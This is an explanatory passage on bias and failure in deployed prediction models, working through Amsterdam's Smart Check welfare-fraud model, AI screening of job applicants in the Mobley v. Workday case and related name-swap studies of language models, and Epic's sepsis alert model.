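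3. The group contains (1 − p) × N sound applications. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rate then depends on the base rate alone. Suppose precision is 0.7 and the model misses 30% of errors in each group:

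| Per 1,000 applicants | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 280 |
| Wrong flags | 60 | 120 |
| Sound applications | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 7.5% | 20% |

People with sound applications are almost three times as likely to face an investigation if they belong to the second group. To lower that group's rate to 7.5% without changing the precision, the model would have to miss about 74% of the errors in that group's applications instead of 30%. If the miss rate stayed at 30%, precision would have to rise to 86%, so a flagged application would be more likely to contain an error in the second group than in the first. The conflict disappears if errors are equally common in both groups or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

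Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Chouldechova's relation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow the gaps between groups on several measures together.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But equal shares would still have left non-Dutch people with sound applications at greater risk of investigation than their Dutch counterparts. The figures in the first table imply that about 53% of Dutch applications were sound, compared with 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, someone with a sound application would have faced a 26% risk of investigation if Dutch and a 34% risk if not.

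### Labels made by earlier investigators

These calculations assume that investigators correctly identified the applications with errors. The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had proved worth investigating. This label is another proxy because it records an official's judgement, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation.

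Past enforcement can skew such labels in different ways. At the hypothetical bank, analysts checked one group more closely and so recorded more of its frauds. Smart Check's training data avoids this problem because it contained only people whom officials had investigated, but that creates another problem. If officials investigate one group on weaker grounds, they will find fewer errors per investigation, and the model will underestimate that group's risk.

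Officials can also judge the same mistake differently depending on the applicant's nationality. Suppose they investigate 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants, and in each group 50 people hid income and 10 forgot a document. If the officials excuse the forgotten documents only for the Dutch applicants, the labels will show 50 errors among the Dutch applicants and 60 among the foreign ones, although both groups behaved the same way.

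As with the health-needs score, a bias test that relies on the same labels can't detect this, because it counts the 10 foreign applicants with missing documents as correct flags and so reports too few false positives among foreigners. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found, surprisingly, that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. The caseworkers may have been biased against Dutch people, or investigators may have been quicker to confirm a suspicion about a foreigner. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

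The training data also overrepresented errors. More than half of the cases were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

The original Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team knew the city would cancel the project unless they fixed the bias against migrants, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others.

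An invented example shows the idea. Suppose the training data has 100 Western applicants, 50 of them with errors, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 with errors. Overall, 55% have errors. The team can make the weighted data show 55% in each group by using these weights:

| | Weight with an error | Weight without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Non-Western | 0.92 | 1.125 |

A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat inputs that correlate with a non-Western nationality as signs of error. If prejudiced investigators created the original difference between the groups, the weights cancel some of the effect of their prejudice, but if the groups really differed, the weights make the model underestimate the errors in one of them.

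Reweighting almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the model's bias against parents, which the city hadn't tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that bias could also survive in combinations of groups, so the model might treat migrants fairly on average but migrant women unfairly.

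Internal tests suggested that the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city ran a live pilot. It had planned to start in March 2023, but according to Lighthouse Reports the pilot ran from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed a closer look. The bias also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones.

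Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model raised too many flags because its threshold was too low, as one would expect of a model trained on data where errors were so common.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the city hadn't reweighted for gender. The applicants may also have differed from those in the training data (a distribution shift). Some of the change may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes alike.

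It's also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff during the pilot. The joint investigation describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' published methodology says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the Smart Check pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The city estimates the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists Smart Check as out of use.

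### Models, caseworkers and random checks

Supporters of welfare scores can reasonably argue that the alternative may also be biased. When Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check model, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. The city had measured that bias only because it was building a model to replace them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping the model was treated as if no unfairness remained. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. With a model, it could at least run the same test on every version and see whether a change had helped.

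Random checks would avoid prejudice in choosing people and give every group the same selection rate and false positive rate. But they would waste a lot of effort and trouble many innocent people. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 out of 100 random checks will find no fraud. Random checks also don't satisfy every definition of fairness. Their precision, the share of checks that find fraud, equals the group's fraud rate, so if fraud rates differ, checks are more often needless in the group with less fraud.

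One argument against the scores is that they haven't worked well enough. Despite a careful design, outside advice and repeated bias tests, Smart Check didn't clearly outperform the caseworkers. One short pilot doesn't prove that no model could, especially when a better threshold might have fixed part of the problem. But the city was testing it on people who could lose income they needed during an investigation, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before continuing.

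Some objections would apply even to an accurate model. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, fears that officials will hide behind "digital walls" and that mistakes will become harder to correct. The childcare model gives some support to this fear, since the officials who handled its cases didn't know why they had received them and so couldn't have told the parents. Its scores also spread into other investigations, which shows that a promise to use a score for one purpose may not last.

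Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials. They probably shouldn't, but that is a better reason to test caseworkers than to excuse a model that fails the test. A fairer way of choosing whom to check would also have done little for the parents in the childcare scandal if officials could still reclaim a year's benefit because a small bill was unpaid.

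De Zwart suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied for it. Such a model could be biased too, and would miss some people who need the money. But the people it wrongly flagged would only receive an offer of help they didn't need.

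## Automated screening of job applicants

Employers use software to decide which job applications to look at more closely. Nearly all of America's 500 largest companies use AI tools to hire or screen applicants, according to TechRadar's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. Experiments have given conflicting results about which groups these tools put at a disadvantage.

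### From CV to shortlist

The software first parses each CV into fields such as job titles, dates and skills, then compares the CV with the job posting. Workday, a software company, sells a tool for this called Candidate Skills Match. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the tool extracts skills from the posting and the application and shows the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

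Other tools rank CVs by similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then calculates

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the posting's vector, b is the CV's, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. To get a · b, the software multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a posting has the vector (4, 3), a CV with the vector (3, 4) scores 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, and a CV with the vector (5, 0) scores 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. The whole text of a CV shapes its vector, so an applicant's name or college can change the score even though neither is a skill.

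An employer can also give the job posting and the CV to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask it for a score or a yes-or-no answer.

Some employers automatically reject applicants who score below a threshold or fail a "knockout question", such as whether they have a driving licence. Others only rank applicants, but that can have the same effect. If 300 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 30 CVs, the person ranked 31st has no chance, even though nobody decided to reject them. The employer probably won't notice that it has rejected a good applicant, because it never sees how well they would have done the job. Software can also misread a CV, as it did with some US immigration recruits.

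### What Derek Mobley alleges

The best-known legal challenge to automated screening of job applicants is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in February 2023. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out the account of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard that allegedly required the same qualifications as the contract role he already had there.

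Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, so it learns to favour applicants who resemble current employees. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which they say could have revealed his race. Workday disputes the claim about training, and told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics".

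The tools could disadvantage a group even if that statement is true. The health-needs score also left out race, and it still understated Black patients' needs.

But Mobley's rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance on each application would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance of an offer is 3%, perhaps because the jobs are popular, that rises to about 1 in 20. With so many people applying, many will have a record like Mobley's even if the software is fair.

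The rejection in the middle of the night is better evidence that software made the decision, but it doesn't show why he was rejected. He may have failed a knockout question that the employer had chosen.

### When a software vendor counts as an employer

American law bans employers from discriminating, and it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Employers traditionally choose whom to reject and whom to interview, and according to Mobley's complaint, Workday's customers had delegated that job to Workday's tools.

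Lin used a hypothetical case to show why vendor liability matters. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the vendor isn't liable either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

Under this theory, a vendor isn't an agent if its software merely applies the employer's own criteria. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age. She also rejected Mobley's argument that Workday is an employment agency, because he hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* adds that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. That left disparate impact, for which Mobley doesn't have to prove intent.

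At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. Lin therefore did not decide whether Mobley is right about the software.

### The age claim and the position in late 2026

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join a collective action on age discrimination. The action covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" without recommending them. Applying a lenient test, Lin held that the main question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for everyone in the group, and left closer scrutiny for later.

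Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. More than 15,000 people joined it.

Workday lost most of the main rulings between March and July 2026:

- In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports.
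- In June she let claims under California law proceed, including those of applicants from other states, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its California headquarters. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she also allowed a cancer survivor's claim that the software can infer a disability from gaps in employment. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.
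- In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September, the plaintiffs asked to turn the lawsuit into a class action that also covers race, sex and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to decertify the age-discrimination collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

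Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a good reason not to infer bias from rejections alone, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because most applications to any employer fail. If a feature cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 8% to 4%, the applicant would still mostly see rejections from both sets of employers.

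Settling the matter would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared when the features were on. But the data Workday handed over don't include ages, and Workday says the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyse age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. That may be right, but applicants cannot check this themselves. Workday can see which customers switched on the features, and it told the court that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed.

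Private lawsuits like this one have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered the federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### Experiments that change only the name

Experiments can test for bias without a company's records. Researchers put different names on the same CV and see whether the result changes. Economists first did this with human employers. In one field experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

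In an early test of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three embedding models to rank more than 550 CVs by similarity to job descriptions (*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*). The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. These percentages measure how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with the 2.1-point gap among human employers.

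More recent results mostly show the opposite. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 language models to act as hiring managers and decide whether to offer applicants a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name.

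Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model from 2023, only the White applicant got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The table shows some of the results. A plus sign means an advantage for White or male names, and a minus sign means an advantage for Black or female names.

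| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, and four showed no clear gap. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, from the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women. These preferences are biased too, and an applicant who loses an interview because he is a White man has been treated unfairly in the same way.

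*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Every bias it found favoured Black over White candidates or women over men.

But some recent results still favour men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five language models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

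### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the experiments used different models. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training changed the direction of the bias. Post-training is the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. On this theory, GPT-3.5 repeated a preference for White names from that text, later post-training overcorrected, and some of the newest models are close to neutral. The theory would also explain why models that favour Black names tend to favour women. It may help explain the 2024 result too, since embedding models usually don't get the kind of post-training chatbots do.

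I think this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and didn't compare any model before and after post-training. Models from the same company and year can also differ. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, while the bigger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had none. Some results also don't fit a general shift towards women and Black people. An and colleagues (2025), whose work Keita and colleagues summarise, had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

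Bias can also depend on the prompt and how realistic the task is. Karvonen and Marks first ran simple tests using prompts with an instruction not to discriminate, and the models showed little bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Large gaps appeared between groups of candidates, although the prompts still included warnings against discrimination. An employer that tests a model with a bare prompt could therefore wrongly conclude that the model is fair.

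Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias either. When Karvonen and Marks took names off the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models treated applicants linked to Morehouse and Howard, which are historically Black, differently from those linked to mostly White universities. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, because they justified biased decisions in neutral terms.

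Changing the models' internal activity did help. Karvonen and Marks measured the average difference in that activity between texts about Black and White people, and between texts about men and women. When a model processed a CV, they moved its activity to halfway between the two groups in each pair. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. An employer that rents a commercial model generally can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

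Finally, the experiments measured different outputs. A model could select more women for interview and still suggest paying them less, so Gao and Keita's results don't necessarily contradict each other. Keita and colleagues also changed the pronouns and descriptions to match the name, so that a "technical lead" in the male version was a "people manager" in the female version. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, they tested the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap.

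None of these experiments tested Workday's tools, so they are better evidence that a particular model can be biased than of what happened to Mobley.

### CVs written by a language model

A screener can also disadvantage people whom discrimination law doesn't protect as a group. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models prefer CVs they wrote to CVs written by people or by other models, even when the content is of equal quality. The measured bias against human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models they tested.

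If employers screen with such models, an applicant who writes her own CV could lose to an equally qualified one who used a chatbot. Using a chatbot herself wouldn't fully solve the problem, because she doesn't know which model the employer uses. An audit that compared only race, sex and age could miss this bias.

### Whether recruiters correct the software

Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Their involvement protects applicants only if they are willing to disagree with the software.

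In a University of Washington experiment, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions and limited their autonomy (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Recruiters may not notice this influence. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how they misjudge how much control they have when they use generative AI.

People can also make screening fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database by hand produced lists that were fairer to both genders than those the AI produced alone, and outcomes were fairer when people deliberated more. But a recruiter with a tight deadline may not deliberate much, and even a careful one can't help applicants ranked so low that nobody opens their CVs.

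### When many employers use the same screener

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this works less well if both use the same software. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, and each one's screener wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006

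or about six in a million. If all ten employers use one screener that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 30%. In between, it depends on how many different screeners the ten employers use:

| Different screeners | Chance that all ten employers reject a qualified applicant |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 0.24% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 30% |

The average number of mistakes is the same in every row. If 1,000 qualified people each apply to all ten employers, the screeners wrongly reject about 3,000 of the 10,000 applications. If each employer uses an independent screener, almost everyone gets past about seven of the ten. If all the employers share one screener, it rejects the same 300 people at all ten and passes the other 700.

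Tests for group bias don't detect this, because the shared screener could wrongly reject 30% of every race, sex and age group and still shut out the same 300 people.

Real screeners fall somewhere between these extremes. Different employers' tools can make the same mistake, such as marking down anyone with a career gap, and human recruiters share prejudices too. But one vendor's tool won't always give a person the same answer, because it compares the CV with a different posting each time. Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer configures them separately. If so, its customers' screeners are far from identical, even though they share a platform.

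A shared screener can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. One that wrongly rejected only 10% of qualified applicants would cut the total number of wrong rejections from 3,000 to 1,000, but all ten employers would reject the same 100 people. Employers could reduce that harm by interviewing a few low-scoring applicants at random. They would also learn how often the screener is wrong.

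## A sepsis alarm that performed poorly in new hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, to warn staff about sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The model looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but researchers at other hospitals found that it missed most patients with sepsis and raised thousands of false alarms.

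About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors need to start treating it early, with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because signs such as a fever or a racing pulse can have many other causes.

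### From a medical record to an alert

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each fact in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weighted facts and turns the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact such as the patient's age, a blood test result or a drug order, and each b is a weight set during training. Epic also penalised large weights, which makes a model less likely to rely on quirks of its training data.

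The software recalculates each patient's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. At two Houston hospitals described in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), once a score had reached 6, the threshold Epic recommended, an alert interrupted the next doctor or nurse who opened the patient's chart, but nobody saw it until then.

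### The Michigan test

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's model, which means they tested it on patients from an organisation that didn't supply its training data. They used 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They reported 2,552 stays with sepsis, 6,971 with an alert and 1,709 in which the model missed the patient's sepsis. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

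| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, so its precision was 12%, and staff would have needed to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations to find each case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

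An alarm is most useful when it finds patients whom doctors have overlooked. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. So the model flagged only about a fifth of the patients with sepsis who weren't treated in time, and only one in every 38 hospital stays with an alert involved such a patient.

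The researchers also used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the score ranked patients, regardless of the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Suppose three patients with sepsis score 9, 6 and 3, and four patients without it score 7, 4, 2 and 1. There are 12 possible pairs. The patient who scored 9 outranks all four patients without sepsis, the one who scored 6 outranks three and the one who scored 3 outranks two, so the AUC is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

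Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan it was 0.63.

### A label that depended on doctors

Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, thinks the gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic's training label counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and hospitals bill differently. The label also put the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label was a proxy, as cost was in the health-needs score. Singh told the University of Michigan that the model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

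The model also used antibiotics as an input, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for its poor performance. In an invented example, a doctor suspects at two o'clock that a patient has sepsis and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past two the software recalculates the patient's score using that order and raises an alert. At five o'clock blood tests show organ damage, which a researcher later takes as the onset of sepsis. By that measure the model gave nearly three hours' warning, even though its alert came 15 minutes after the doctor ordered treatment.

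This seems to have happened often. Kamran and colleagues tested the model on a later set of Michigan patients and found an AUC of 0.62. Dutta and colleagues report that this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when Kamran's team kept only the scores from before treatment began. Most of the model's apparent predictive ability for these patients therefore probably came from information supplied by their doctors.

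### Different patients and different records

Even a model with a good label can fail in a new hospital because of distribution shift. If x is what a patient's record contains and y is whether the patient has sepsis, the patients at a hospital follow a distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the mix of patients and records. The second, p(y | x), is the chance of sepsis given a patient's record. A hospital with many cancer patients has a different p(x), and a model trained elsewhere may have had few such patients in its training data. A change in p(y | x) is usually worse, because the rule the model learned is then wrong.

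Record-keeping can change p(y | x) even if patients' bodies are the same everywhere. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and 40% of the patients they test have it. Another hospital tests everyone who arrives by ambulance, and 4% of them have it. A model trained at the first hospital learns to treat a lactate order as a strong warning sign, so it will raise many false alarms at the second.

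The first version of Epic's model performed very differently from one hospital to another. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, report that its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A likely reason is that very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with it.

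This is overgeneralisation from three health systems to hundreds of hospitals.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses.

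That is true, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it did miss. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The threshold used, a score of 6, was within Epic's recommended range.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is a fair point, because prompt treatment could have saved some of their lives. Whether it justifies the alarm depends on how much extra work and harm the other alerts could cause. Staff would have had to check thousands of other patients, and false alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics.

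Singh told the University of Michigan that the two sides disagreed over how to define the onset of sepsis. He said Epic's definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning, but he didn't accuse the company of miscalculating.

### Later tests of the first version

The Houston study is one of the largest tests of the model's first version. Ostermayer and colleagues examined all 145,885 adult visits to the emergency departments of two county hospitals in 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of these, a precision of just under 8%.

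The reported sensitivity of 14.7% is too favourable because it leaves out about 1,700 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but not within six hours of each other. If these patients count as misses, the model gave a timely alert for 550 of 5,433 patients with sepsis, or 10%. Counting any alert during the hospital stay raises sensitivity to 41%, but the median time between alert and sepsis was zero minutes, so many of those alerts were no use as a warning.

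Some of the delay may have occurred because the alert appeared only when somebody opened the chart. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

Patel and colleagues combined the published evidence on all of Epic's prediction tools, including 22 external validations with more than 2.3 million patients. Only three of these studies, covering 11 sites, tested the sepsis model. Its average AUC was 0.65, and the plausible range for that average, 0.61 to 0.70, didn't overlap with the range Epic had reported. Tools for predicting readmission and death within a year also performed worse than Epic had reported. The average is a poor guide to any one hospital, though, because almost all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance.

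According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of these studies concerned its older models and that it already advises customers to test and adapt its models locally.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also fail in a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the disease. The clearest examples come from chest X-rays.

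Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays, so a network could do well just by detecting where an X-ray came from. A rule that used only this information, ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, had an AUC of 0.86.

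Networks trained to recognise which hospital a picture came from were right more than 99.9% of the time, partly because of details such as the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The pneumonia network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on new pictures from those sources, but only 0.82 on pictures from Indiana University.

The same thing happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that networks trained this way relied on features such as lettering at the edge of the X-ray. The networks looked highly accurate on held-out X-rays from the same collections but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

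Held-out data from the same source can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Epic's model may have used antibiotic orders as a shortcut. These orders predicted the label very well, but they were a sign that a doctor was already worried.

### The locally trained version

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which a hospital can train on its own past patients. It uses boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no rules. Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage and suspected infection. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose the definition (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

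Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. The table shows the results with each threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
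| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before they had a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching 42% of the total.

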